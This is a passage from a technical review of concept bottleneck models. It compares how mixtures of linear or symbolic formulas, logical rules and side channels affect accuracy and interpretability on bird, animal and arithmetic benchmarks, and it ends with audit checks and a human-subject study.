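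In the symbolic variant, the formulas can be nonlinear. Training starts with small neural networks in place of the formulas. For each network, an evolutionary search then looks for a short equation that reproduces its output on the examples the selector sent to it, using only operations the user allows. The equations then replace the networks, and further training adjusts the constants in the equations. A user who doesn't want sines in the equations can repeat the search without them and keep the trained encoder and selector.

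### An earlier version with logical rules

*Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (Debot, Giannini and colleagues, 2024) introduced the selector in its Concept Memory Reasoner, which uses logical rules instead of linear formulas. Each class has its own list of rules, and the selector chooses from each list separately. For each concept, a rule can require its presence, require its absence, or ignore it. If the rule for a crow is "black wings and no white belly", a bird that scores 0.9 for black wings and 0.2 for a white belly satisfies it with probability 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72.

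Because the rules are fixed, a program can check properties of the whole list before anyone uses the model. On the CelebA faces, Debot and colleagues verified that their model never predicts wavy hair for a person it scores as bald, whichever rule it selects. Users can also add rules during training. On MNIST-Addition, the researchers allowed the model too few rules to cover all the digit pairs, and it learned some incorrect ones. After they added a few correct rules by hand, the model corrected its remaining rules.

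They also prove that the model can reproduce any yes/no classifier, whatever the model's concepts mean. The proof needs three rules: one that is always true, one that requires every concept to be present, and one that requires every concept to be absent. To answer "yes", the selector picks the rule that is always true. To answer "no", it picks the all-present rule if any concept scores below 0.5, and the all-absent rule otherwise. With these rules, they write, the selector "simply becomes a proxy for y".

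To discourage this, they reward rules that resemble the examples they accept. For each positive example, the likelihood is multiplied by 1 for every concept that matches the rule, 0.5 for every concept the rule ignores, and 0 for every concept that contradicts it. With three concepts, the rule that is always true has a likelihood of 1/8 per example, while "black wings and no white belly" has a likelihood of 1/2 for a typical crow.

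The reward does not apply to negative examples. Suppose ravens have the same concepts as crows. The selector can apply the sensible crow rule to crows and "white belly and no black wings" to ravens, so the answer for ravens is "no". The selector alone then separates the two species, even though every rule on the list looks reasonable.

### How much the selector can pass on

Debot and Marra treat the choice of rule as a side channel, and the same reasoning applies to linear formulas. A hard choice among M formulas carries at most log₂ M bits, or 1 bit for two formulas and about 2.3 bits for five. Naming one of 200 equally common bird species takes about 7.6 bits. If a model had five formulas and all of them ignored the concepts, it could output only five species, so its accuracy could not exceed 2.5%.

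A few bits can matter much more in combination with the concepts. For one concept vector, M formulas can produce at most M different labels, so the ceiling on accuracy from the second section becomes

accuracy ≤ Σ P(c) · (sum of the M largest values of P(y | c))

In the earlier set of 100 crows, ravens and gulls, two concepts allowed at most 76% accuracy. Using two formulas raises that limit to 100%, because no concept vector in the set belongs to more than two species. Formula A could be "crow if the wings are black, otherwise gull", and formula B "gull if the belly is white, otherwise raven". A perfect selector would send every crow to A, and every raven and black-winged gull to B. Both formulas are easy to read, but neither explains how the model distinguishes crows from ravens.

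If there are at least as many formulas as classes, the model does not need concepts. Each formula can have zero weights and a bias that always favours one class, so the selector picks the class directly. For a two-class task, M = 2 is enough, so the limit of log₂ M bits does not prevent this.

The Concept Memory Reasoner can pass on more information because it chooses a rule separately for each class. With the ten bird species and up to three rules per species that Debot and colleagues used, the choices of one rule per species could carry up to 10 × log₂ 3 = 15.8 bits, while naming one of the ten species takes only 3.3 bits.

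A soft mixture, which averages the formulas' predictions, has no such limit, because each mixing probability is a real number. It can also produce a label that no single formula would. Suppose that, for the same concept scores, formula A gives 55% crow and 45% gull, while formula B gives 55% raven and 45% gull. A hard choice predicts crow or raven, but an equal mixture predicts gull, which gets 45% while crow and raven get 27.5% each. De Santis and colleagues use a hard choice at test time, whereas the Concept Memory Reasoner averages its rules.

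### How many formulas a curved relationship needs

De Santis and colleagues prove that a single formula can approximate a continuous function as closely as desired if it may contain sums, products and a suitable nonlinear function, and that enough linear formulas can do the same. The single formula is a neural network written out in full, so nobody could read it. The result for linear formulas sets no limit on how many the model may need.

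The second result gives a rate. Suppose the function f depends on n concepts, each with values between a and b. With M linear formulas, each responsible for one region of the concept space, the largest error is at most

C · (b − a)² · S / M^(2/n)

where C is a constant and S measures how strongly f curves. Halving this bound takes 2^(n/2) times as many formulas. That is twice as many for 2 concepts and 32 times as many for 10. For the 112 bird concepts, it is about 7 × 10¹⁶ times as many. With 10 concepts, going from one formula to five lowers the bound by only 28%.

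The theorem assumes that f is smooth and that the selector always identifies the right region. It requires only that the regions have equal volume, but this is not enough, and the proof uses a regular grid. For example, if f depends only on the second concept, dividing the space by the value of the first never reduces the error. With ten concepts, a regular grid that halves the range of each has 1,024 cells and would lower the bound to a quarter of its original value. The theorem also does not cover missing concepts, because it treats f as a function of the concepts the model has.

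Yes/no concepts take only the values 0 and 1, so a few formulas may be enough. Two are enough for the exclusive-or example with the red crown and the streaked breast. If c₁ is the crown score, the margin of the first species is c₁ − 0.5 for birds with plain breasts and 0.5 − c₁ for birds with streaked breasts. The selector needs only the streaked-breast concept to choose between them.

In such a case, the builder can give the selector the hard concept scores instead of the photograph. The selector then makes the head more flexible without adding information from outside the concepts. On MNIST-Addition, Debot and colleagues gave the selector only the concept predictions, and the model still reached 97.3% accuracy.

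### Accuracy with one to five formulas

De Santis and colleagues compared the models on animals (AWA2), birds (CUB) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). They also tested them on AWA2 with only 9 of its 85 concepts and on CUB with only 22 of its 112. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. The neural-network head receives only the concept scores and has no selector.

| Model | AWA2 | AWA2, 9 concepts | CUB | CUB, 22 concepts | CIFAR-10 |
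|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 linear formula | 97.6 | 74.2 | 68.6 | 54.6 | 81.5 |
| 2 linear formulas | 97.6 | 97.3 | 70.0 | 68.4 | 85.5 |
| 5 linear formulas | 97.5 | 97.3 | 70.5 | 69.1 | 85.6 |
| Neural-network head | 97.5 | 74.5 | 70.4 | 56.1 | 81.8 |
| LICEM | 97.6 | 97.5 | 70.4 | 73.0 | 87.3 |
| Deep Concept Reasoner | 26.0 | 96.6 | 19.8 | 61.5 | 17.2 |
| Concept Memory Reasoner, 5 rules | 96.5 | 96.6 | 0.4 | 60.6 | 13.6 |
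| Black box | 97.6 | 97.6 | 81.7 | 81.3 | 87.6 |

Nearly all the benefit comes from adding a second formula. Results with three or four formulas were within half a point of those with two, and a fifth added little.

The second formula helps most when concepts are missing. With nine animal concepts, it raises accuracy by 23 points, almost to the level of the black box. The nine concepts fail to distinguish some animals, and the selector uses the image to tell them apart. The form of the head is not the main problem, since a neural-network head is no better than a single linear formula. The choice between two formulas adds only one bit, but that can be enough if the animals with identical concepts come mostly in pairs.

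The sizes of the trained models also suggest that the selector sorts animals by species. De Santis and colleagues report the total size of the equations that each model uses. The model with nine concepts and two formulas has 100 equations, two for each of the 50 animals, but the reported total corresponds to about 66. If the model predicted every animal at least once, about 34 animals each received only one of the two formulas.

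On the full bird dataset, the second formula adds only 1.4 points, and the model stays 11 points below the black box. One reason may be that the formulas are trained on the true voted concepts, which already identify nearly every species, so the selector has little to learn. At test time the encoder makes mistakes, and a choice among five formulas cannot correct errors spread over 112 concepts. The concept embedding model, whose vectors can carry much more information, reached 81.8%.

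The two rule-based models fail on the large concept sets because one wrong concept is enough to make a rule false. The Concept Memory Reasoner predicted 95.1% of the bird concepts correctly. If its errors were independent, it would get all 112 right for about 0.4% of the photographs. In a linear formula, one wrong score affects only one contribution. Debot and colleagues adjust a training weight to make rules ignore unreliable concepts, so better tuning might have reduced these failures.

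In its original paper, the Concept Memory Reasoner also made up for missing concepts. Without the concepts for the digits 0 and 1, it reached 94.7% accuracy on MNIST-Addition. The best head that received only the concept scores, a decision tree, reached 77.6%.

### Predicting numbers

In four other tasks, the model predicts a number instead of a class. In dSprites, the target is a curved function of a shape's position, and in Pendulum it is the horizontal position of a swinging weight. MNIST-Arithmetic shows two digits and an arithmetic sign, but only the digits are concepts. MAWPS contains word problems with three numbers and four possible solution formulas. The table gives the mean absolute error.

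| Model | dSprites | Pendulum | MNIST-Arithmetic | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 linear formula | 1.13 | 3.04 | 8.54 | 5.43 |
| 2 linear formulas | 1.02 | 1.74 | 5.94 | 4.15 |
| 3 linear formulas | 0.97 | 1.15 | 3.50 | 2.98 |
| 4 linear formulas | 1.02 | 0.91 | 2.74 | 2.64 |
| 5 linear formulas | 0.94 | 0.72 | 2.52 | 2.49 |
| 1 symbolic formula | 1.01 | 0.33 | 8.58 | 5.12 |
| 4 symbolic formulas | 0.99 | 0.27 | 2.85 | 1.40 |
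| LICEM | 0.91 | 0.77 | 1.55 | 0.77 |
| Black box | 0.93 | 0.14 | 2.12 | 0.79 |

Linear formulas are less accurate on Pendulum because the true relationship is a curve, 8 sin θ + 10, where θ is the pendulum's angle. The symbolic search found almost exactly this equation, and its single formula has less than half the error of five linear ones. When De Santis and colleagues allowed only addition and subtraction, the error rose to 3.80.

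On MNIST-Arithmetic, no single formula can work, because the same two digits have a different result for each sign. The symbolic model recovered multiplication, division and addition, and learned subtraction as the first digit minus 0.83 times the second. The four linear formulas are harder to interpret, because a user who reads every weight may still not know which operation a formula stands for. One is close to addition. Two others have large positive weights on both digits, so they probably approximate multiplication. The last, roughly 0.69 times the first digit minus 0.58 times the second, seems to cover both subtraction and division.

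LICEM has the lowest error on MNIST-Arithmetic, lower even than the 2.67 of a mixture given the four correct formulas. Part of this advantage comes from LICEM's more accurate encoder, whose digit estimates were off by 0.58 on average, compared with 0.92 for that mixture.

### What happens after a correction

To test concept interventions, De Santis and colleagues added a little noise to the inputs and replaced a growing share of the predicted concepts with their true values. On the regression tasks, the symbolic model's error fell to almost zero once every concept was correct. In classification, the model with several linear formulas improved the most among those whose formulas a user can inspect in advance.

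In a repeat of the number-prediction tests with inputs that were half noise, LICEM's mean error rose to about 100 and stayed high even after every concept was corrected. Mixtures with the true formulas, or with close symbolic copies, recovered well. Noise can change LICEM's weights without limit, whereas in an M-CBE it can at worst make the selector pick the wrong formula. The test favoured the mixtures somewhat, because each had as many formulas as the task required.

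Correcting a concept does not change the selector's choice. If the selector mistakes a plus sign for a multiplication sign, the model will output 15 for 3 + 5 even after a user has confirmed both digits. The user can at least see which formula the model applied, and software could let her choose another.

### Choosing the number of formulas

If a neural-network head on the same concept scores is clearly more accurate than one linear formula, a few more formulas may help, and the safest selector reads only the hard concept scores. If the network is no more accurate than one formula but a second formula raises accuracy, as with the nine animal concepts, the selector is probably supplying information missing from the concept scores.

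That information may correspond to a concept people can name. To find it, the builder can compare inputs that have the same concept scores but receive different formulas. On MNIST-Arithmetic, this would reveal the arithmetic sign, which could then be added as a concept.

Otherwise, the builder can add formulas until accuracy on held-out data levels off, keeping the number of formulas, M, well below the number of classes. Each extra formula also gives people more to read. Five formulas for 200 species and 112 concepts have 112,000 weights, and the penalty that De Santis and colleagues used to shorten their linear formulas removed almost none of them.

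Barbiero counts mixtures of linear models as interpretable by construction, while De Santis and colleagues concede that their selector is a black box. How much this matters depends on how often the selector's choice affects the label. A builder can find an upper limit by applying all M formulas to every test image. When all the formulas give the same label, the selector cannot have affected it, so its choice matters at most on the share of images where the formulas disagree.

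Several signs suggest that the selector is acting as the classifier:

- A formula has weights near zero and a large bias in favour of one class.
- Two formulas differ mainly in their biases.
- Among images with the same concept scores, the chosen formula predicts the label.

The last sign is the most informative, because the concepts cannot explain why a selector chooses different formulas for crows and ravens with identical concept scores. A selector may legitimately choose different formulas for crows and gulls if their concepts differ.

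## Testing whether the explanation accounts for the prediction

Residuals, concept embeddings and weight networks, like the selector in an M-CBE, contain parts that nobody can interpret. A builder can test how much the label depends on those parts, and whether each concept score responds to the feature it is named after.

### Readable formulas and readable inputs

Debot and Marra call a model functionally interpretable if a person can read the formula that turns the concepts and any side channel into a label. In their terms, a prediction is representation interpretable if it uses only inputs that people can interpret, which in their models are the concepts. A linear layer that takes an unnamed neuron as input is functionally interpretable, but its predictions are not representation interpretable. The reverse is true of a neural network that receives only hard concept scores.

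A linear explanation accounts for the prediction only if the model has both properties. Reading the weights is enough to establish the first. The second can hold to varying degrees, because a side channel may determine the label for some photographs and make no difference for others.

### Running the model without its side channel

To measure the second property, Debot and Marra compare two ways of running the same trained model:

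default mode: p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) · p(z | x) · p(y | c, z)

bottleneck mode: p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) · p(z) · p(y | c, z)

Here z is whatever the side channel carries, such as a residual, a set of weights or a choice of rule. In bottleneck mode, z no longer depends on the input, so two photographs can get different labels only if their concepts differ. The simplest p(z) is the distribution of side-channel values over the training data. When z is a vector, this is slow to compute, so Debot and Marra use the average vector instead.

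Their Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of inputs for which both modes give the same label. In the earlier residual example, the concepts gave crow a margin of 1.20 over gull, and the residual of −1.50 changed the label to gull. If the average residual is −0.10, bottleneck mode gives crow a margin of 1.10. The two modes give different labels, so this photograph lowers the score.

The completeness score of Havasi and colleagues cannot detect this kind of reliance on unnamed neurons. Suppose the concepts determine the label, but the linear layer gives them all zero weight and predicts the label from one unnamed neuron. The completeness score is 1, because the neuron adds no information about the label beyond what the concepts provide. In bottleneck mode the neuron is constant, so the model gives every input the same label.

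A high SIS can still be misleading when one label is common. If the full model labels 80% of faces young and bottleneck mode labels every face young, the score is 80% even though the concepts have no effect in bottleneck mode. The score also doesn't measure how strongly the side channel affects the total. Suppose the average residual is zero, but one crow photograph has a residual of +5.00, and both modes predict crow. If a birdwatcher corrects the white belly, the concept part falls from 1.20 to −1.60, but the full margin is still positive at 3.40, so the full model's label stays the same.

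### How precise the score is

On a sample of n independent test inputs, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the measured score is off by ε or more to 2e^(−2nε²). Debot and Marra give the example of a score of 60% on 1,000 inputs and state a 95% interval from 58% to 62%. That interval is too narrow. Setting the bound to 0.05 gives

ε = √(ln 40 / 2,000) ≈ 0.043

so the interval runs from about 55.7% to 64.3%. An error of two points either way would require about 4,600 inputs. The usual normal approximation is less cautious than Hoeffding's bound, and even that gives about three points either way for 1,000 inputs.

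### Training a model to rely less on its side channel

Debot and Marra also add the difference between the two modes to the training loss:

task loss + α · concept loss + β · D(default prediction, bottleneck prediction)

D can be any measure of the distance between two probability distributions. One option is the total variation distance, which for two classes is the absolute difference between the two modes' probabilities for one class. In the example with a residual of +5.00, the probability of crow is 77% in bottleneck mode and 99.8% in the full model, so the distance is about 0.23. The penalty therefore discourages a dominant side channel even when both modes predict the same label.

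Debot and Marra tested five kinds of model on CelebA, where the labels were whether a person is male, young or attractive, and on MNIST-Addition. All the models used hard scores, and the label loss did not update the concept encoder. Both choices limit leakage through the scores. When they trained for accuracy alone, the models had low independence scores. This happened even with flexible heads on MNIST-Addition, where the concepts are sufficient to predict the label without a side channel. The penalty raised the independence scores, and its weight β determined how much accuracy the models lost.

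The results on MNIST-Addition depended on the head:

| Model | Readable formula | Result on MNIST-Addition with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Residual with neural-network head | No | Accurate without relying on the side channel |
| Concept embeddings | No | Accurate without relying on the side channel |
| Residual with linear head | Yes | Either accurate or independent of the side channel |
| Deep Concept Reasoner | Yes | Either accurate or independent of the side channel |
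| Concept Memory Reasoner | Yes | Either accurate or independent of the side channel |
| Concept Memory Reasoner with rules from decision trees | Yes | Nearly perfect accuracy and independence |

The Concept Memory Reasoner could have done better, since in bottleneck mode it applies all its rules at once and predicts a label if any rule for it holds. Debot and Marra found that it did not learn suitable rules by itself, but when they supplied rules from decision trees, it solved the task from the concepts alone. They switched off the reward for rules that resemble the training examples, so the results may not carry over to the original design.

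On CelebA, the penalty lowered the linear residual model's accuracy only slightly, from 84.94% to 84.75%. Many of the largest weights for "young" belonged to unnamed neurons in the model trained without the penalty, while large weights belonged to concepts such as grey hair in the model trained with it. Corrections also helped more after training with the penalty. Switching the side channel off at random and training the concept part to predict the label by itself each raised the independence score less than the penalty did.

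### Where the accuracy on CUB comes from

A model can score 100% on Debot and Marra's measure and still have concept scores that respond to the wrong things. Saralajew and colleagues examined this on the CUB birds. When they kept only the image–concept pairs annotators were most certain about, agreement between the voted labels and the original marks rose only from about 82% to 84%, so annotators' uncertainty accounts for little of the disagreement.

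The best of three kinds of classifier, given only the original marks, identifies the species in 37.5% of photographs. A concept model can exceed this figure, because the marks contain errors and record only yes or no for a feature such as a curved beak, while a photograph shows how curved it is. But concept models usually exceed 70%, so much of their accuracy needs another explanation.

They trained linear probes to find where the extra information is. These are simple classifiers that predict the species from one part of a finished model. The table gives species accuracy in per cent for models trained on the voted labels or the original per-image labels.

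| Training labels | Model | Own head | Probe on soft scores | Probe on hard scores | Probe on embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voted | Ordinary bottleneck | 72.6 | 69.0 | 68.5 | |
| Voted | Concept embeddings | 76.9 | 69.7 | 69.5 | 75.0 |
| Per image | Ordinary bottleneck | 58.2 | 57.2 | 52.1 | |
| Per image | Concept embeddings | 67.5 | 52.2 | 38.8 | 68.6 |

For concept embeddings, the gap between the model's own head and the probe on soft scores is 7.2 points with voted labels and 15.3 with per-image labels. The probe on the embeddings nearly closes the first gap and more than closes the second, so the embeddings contain species information that the soft scores lack. Saralajew and colleagues rounded the scores of an embedding model and looked up the species with the closest voted concept list. For about one in five photographs, that species differed from the model's prediction.

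The ordinary bottleneck model has no path around its scores, so its gap of 3.6 points must come from differences between the probe and the original head. Part of the 7.2-point gap may have the same cause, but the 15.3-point gap is harder to explain this way because the ordinary model's gap was only 1.0 point with the same labels.

With per-image labels, the embedding model's hard scores identify 38.8% of species, close to the 37.5% identified by the human marks, while the ordinary model's hard scores identify 52.1%. The embedding model may therefore keep more of the extra information out of its displayed scores than the ordinary model does, although both models predict only about 80% of the per-image concepts correctly.

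### How species information enters the scores

Saralajew and colleagues next restricted how much of the photograph each concept score could use. They trained only on the voted concepts, with a separate set of features for each, and used images of 224 by 224 pixels. A probe then predicted the species from the finished scores.

| Region behind each score | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from scores |
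|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Much of the species information therefore depends on a wide view of the bird. Some of this dependence is legitimate, because a tiny patch cannot show the shape of a wing. Concept accuracy falls along with species accuracy, and at 9 pixels fewer species can be identified from the scores than from the human marks. Saralajew and colleagues do not treat the differences as exact causal effects of region size, because changing the image network also changes other things.

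Adding a loss on the species labels to the 33-pixel model's training raised the accuracy of species predictions made from the scores from 43% to 55%, but it lowered concept accuracy from 90% to 71%.

They also suspect that the length of the image's feature vector carries species information. Normalising both the features and the concept weights, so that only their directions mattered, lowered a standard model's species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4%. The drop is weak evidence for their explanation, because a probe on another model with shared features and normalised scores still reached 64.7%. The standard model may have trained badly after the change.

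### Whether a score responds to the right part of the bird

With the 33-pixel model, Saralajew and colleagues could identify the patch that produced each score, so they checked whether it lay within about 34 pixels of the body part named in the concept. With voted labels, it did for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts and 1% of tail concepts. The model often used the head to predict the colour of the body, because all photographs of a species have the same voted labels and the head is enough to recognise the species. Training on per-image labels changed the figures to 59%, 46% and 8%.

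They also blurred the relevant body part and measured how far the concept score fell. In the 33-pixel model, whose scores range from −1 to 1, the score fell by 0.437 on average, 0.355 more than when they blurred a random region. In the concept embedding model, whose scores range from 0 to 1, it fell by 0.034, only 0.017 more than for a random region. Yet the blurring changed the embedding model's predicted species in 19.4% of cases. A user looking only at the concept scores would often see no reason for the new label.

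The fall may be small partly because it was measured in probabilities. If blurring lowers a logit from 6 to 3, the probability falls only from 0.998 to 0.953, although the evidence for the concept has weakened a lot. Measuring the change in logits would show whether this is the case. Saralajew and colleagues compare each model only with its own controls, because the two models also used different image networks and cropping. They did not test corrections, and their figures apply to one dataset with 112 concepts.

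### The dispute over formulas chosen from the input

Researchers disagree about whether a readable formula is enough to explain a prediction when a network chooses the formula. In *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*, De Santis and colleagues argue that choosing a formula from the input keeps accuracy high "while preserving semantic transparency". Their reason is that the chosen formula operates only on concepts. A user who knows the formula and the concept scores can calculate the label herself.

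Debot and Marra count the choice as an uninterpretable side channel, even when the network that makes it uses only information found in the concepts. In their example, a Deep Concept Reasoner detects five concepts and applies the rule "all five are present". The label is correct, but a rule requiring only the first two concepts, or one that is always true, would have given the same label. The explanation doesn't show why the network chose the five-concept rule. This is a change of view for Debot, who was the lead author of the paper that introduced the Concept Memory Reasoner and its selector.

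De Santis and colleagues are right that the contributions are exact for the chosen formula. But as Debot and Marra argue, this does not show that the concepts determined the label, since free weights can reproduce any classifier. A claim about why the model chose crow over raven should meet Debot and Marra's standard, because a network that recognises the species can choose a formula that gives the matching label.

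How much this matters also depends on how much information the selector can pass on. A hard choice between two formulas carries at most one bit, while LICEM's weights have no such limit. If a selector receives only hard concept scores, the whole model is a function of the concepts, so the model's inputs are readable by Debot and Marra's definitions, although the selector is still a neural network that nobody can read.

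Espinosa Zarlenga questions whether removing extra information should be the goal. He argues that the evidence that leakage harms interpretability is often inconclusive, and that incomplete concept sets are normal in practice. When the set is incomplete, a model often needs some leakage to be accurate and respond well to corrections. He proposes a training objective that encourages this benign leakage.

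Saralajew and colleagues accept this argument, but want model builders to locate the extra information before crediting the accuracy to the concepts. This condition is reasonable because information that distinguishes crows from ravens changes the meaning of "black wings: 0.91" if it is hidden in that score, but not if it is in a separate residual. In both cases, users need to know that the named concepts alone would not have separated the species.

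### Five checks in order

The first checks below need only the trained model and its test data, while the later ones need edited inputs. None of the test data should have influenced training or the choice of model.

1. Run the model in bottleneck mode. For LICEM or a self-explaining network, this means keeping the concept scores and replacing the weights and bias with their training averages, which leaves an ordinary linear head. Compare the SIS with the agreement expected by chance. If each mode calls 80% of faces young, for example, unrelated predictions would agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. A score close to chance should worry a reader, and so should a large fall in accuracy. Averaged weights may work badly together, so the builder should also train one set of global weights on the same scores. If that head is as accurate as the full model, the variable weights are unnecessary.

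2. Train a linear probe on the soft scores and another on the hard scores. Bottleneck mode shows what the model's own formula can do without the side channel, while a probe shows what any linear formula could do with the scores. If the full model beats both probes by much more than the one to four points found for an ordinary bottleneck, the label probably depends on information outside the scores or on nonlinear combinations of them. A nonlinear probe can separate these cases. If the probes beat a classifier trained on the true concepts, the scores contain extra information. Random concepts can also give high accuracy, so a good probe result does not show that the names are right.

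3. Measure how much of the margin comes from the bias, including any residual. In the restaurant review, the bias contributed −3.30 and the concepts +2.30, so the bias made up 59% of the total absolute contribution. This share depends on how the builder words the concepts. Replacing "good service" with "bad service" would change its contribution from 0.20 to −0.80 and the bias to −2.30, which lowers the share to 44% without changing the prediction. The two bias tests described for LICEM are more reliable. A reader should worry if the label often changes when the training average replaces the bias, or if the bias alone predicts the label almost as well as the full model.

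4. Test whether the weights are stable. Group test inputs that have the same hard scores and see how much each weight varies within a group. With many concepts, exact matches will be rare, so the rewriting test described for LICEM is easier. A weight that changes sign is the clearest warning, because the same concept then counts for a class in one input and against it in another. The weights may have a good reason to differ, but the builder should be able to say what it is.

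5. Remove the evidence for a concept. In a photograph, blur the relevant body part and compare the result with blurring another region of the same size. In a review, delete the sentence about the waiter and compare the result with deleting an unrelated sentence. The concept's logit should change more than in the control. The worst result is a new label with almost unchanged scores and contributions that no longer match the visible evidence. A model can pass the first four checks and fail this one, in which case the scores do determine the label but their names are misleading.

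Schmalwasser and colleagues offer an additional check for cases where the builder trained the concept encoder on other images. They train a simple classifier to tell the concept-training images from the images the model will classify. If the classifier can do this easily, the concept predictions are more likely to be wrong on the new images.

### Which models researchers have tested

No published work discussed here applies all five checks to one model.

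| Check | Models |
|---|---|
| Bottleneck mode | Residual models, concept embeddings, Deep Concept Reasoner, Concept Memory Reasoner |
| Probe on scores | Ordinary bottleneck, concept embeddings, the model limited to image patches |
| Share from bias or residual | Steerling-8B, as a share of token scores |
| Weight stability | Self-explaining networks |
| Occlusion | Concept embeddings, the model limited to image patches |

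Debot and Marra cite LICEM and describe Sawada and Nakamura's model, which has sample-dependent weights for named concepts, but they don't test either one. The audit by Saralajew and colleagues doesn't include LICEM or self-explaining networks. The stability tests on self-explaining networks don't show how much of the label comes from the concepts.

LICEM becomes a linear head with global weights when its weights and bias are fixed, as the linear residual model does when its residual is fixed. It would therefore probably have the same trade-off between accuracy and independence on MNIST-Addition. None of the work covered here measures this.

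The closest evidence on LICEM's stability is a plot by De Santis and colleagues in *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*. It shows the weights LICEM gave to brown underparts when scoring photographs for the crested auklet, a seabird. The weights spread continuously around zero, so brown underparts counted for the auklet in some photographs and against it in others. A mixture of two linear formulas had only two values for this weight. The plot covers one concept and one species, and it does not compare photographs with the same concept scores.

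There is also some evidence that changing LICEM's concepts changes its predictions. On the restaurant reviews, De Santis and colleagues found that switching the "good food" concept from absent to present had an average effect of 0.75 in LICEM, compared with 0.29 in the concept embedding model and −0.02 with a linear head. On the drug reviews, the "effectiveness" concept had a smaller effect in LICEM (0.14) than in the embedding model (0.43). These effects may include changes in the embedding, so measuring them cannot replace bottleneck mode.

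### What happened when people used concept models

A model may pass every technical check without helping anyone make better decisions. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested this with 705 participants across two online studies. Participants judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent in one study and distinguished two species of sparrow in the other.

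Both models had six yes/no concepts and a linear head. Each participant classified ten items, eight of which the model got right. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see no prediction, only the predicted label, the label with the detected concepts, or the same information with the option to change the concepts and see the new prediction. The table gives the participants' accuracy.

| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
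|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

People did better with concepts than with no support, but neither study found a significant overall advantage over showing only the label. People with access to the concepts did slightly better than the model alone, which would have scored 80% on these items. Concepts were most useful on emails that the model misclassified, where people who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label.

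Participants mostly used corrections as intended. For the sparrows, they changed 33% of the concepts that the model had detected wrongly and 5% of those it had detected correctly. For the emails, where concepts such as "time pressure" are more subjective, they changed 22% and 9%. Sparrow classifications were more accurate when participants had changed at least one concept (88% against 79%), but changing concepts made no significant difference for the emails.

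About a third of the people who could change concepts never did so. When Bogani and colleagues excluded them from the sparrow study, the remaining group reached 86%, significantly above the group that saw only the label. The result is fragile (p = 0.049), and the people who chose to interact may have been more motivated. Bogani and colleagues answer that the same exclusion produced no such gain in the email study. That makes motivation a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out.

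Overall trust did not differ significantly between the groups with AI support, but participants who used the corrections rated the model lower on whether it could outperform a novice. Seeing its concept errors may have made them more sceptical, which can be useful when the model is wrong one time in five.

The researchers in the sparrow study also avoided the main problem with the CUB labels by choosing photographs in which all six features were visible and checking the annotations by hand. Participants saw which concepts the model detected, but not how much each one contributed to the label. The studies therefore support showing a few clear concepts that people can correct, but they did not test whether showing the linear weights also helps.
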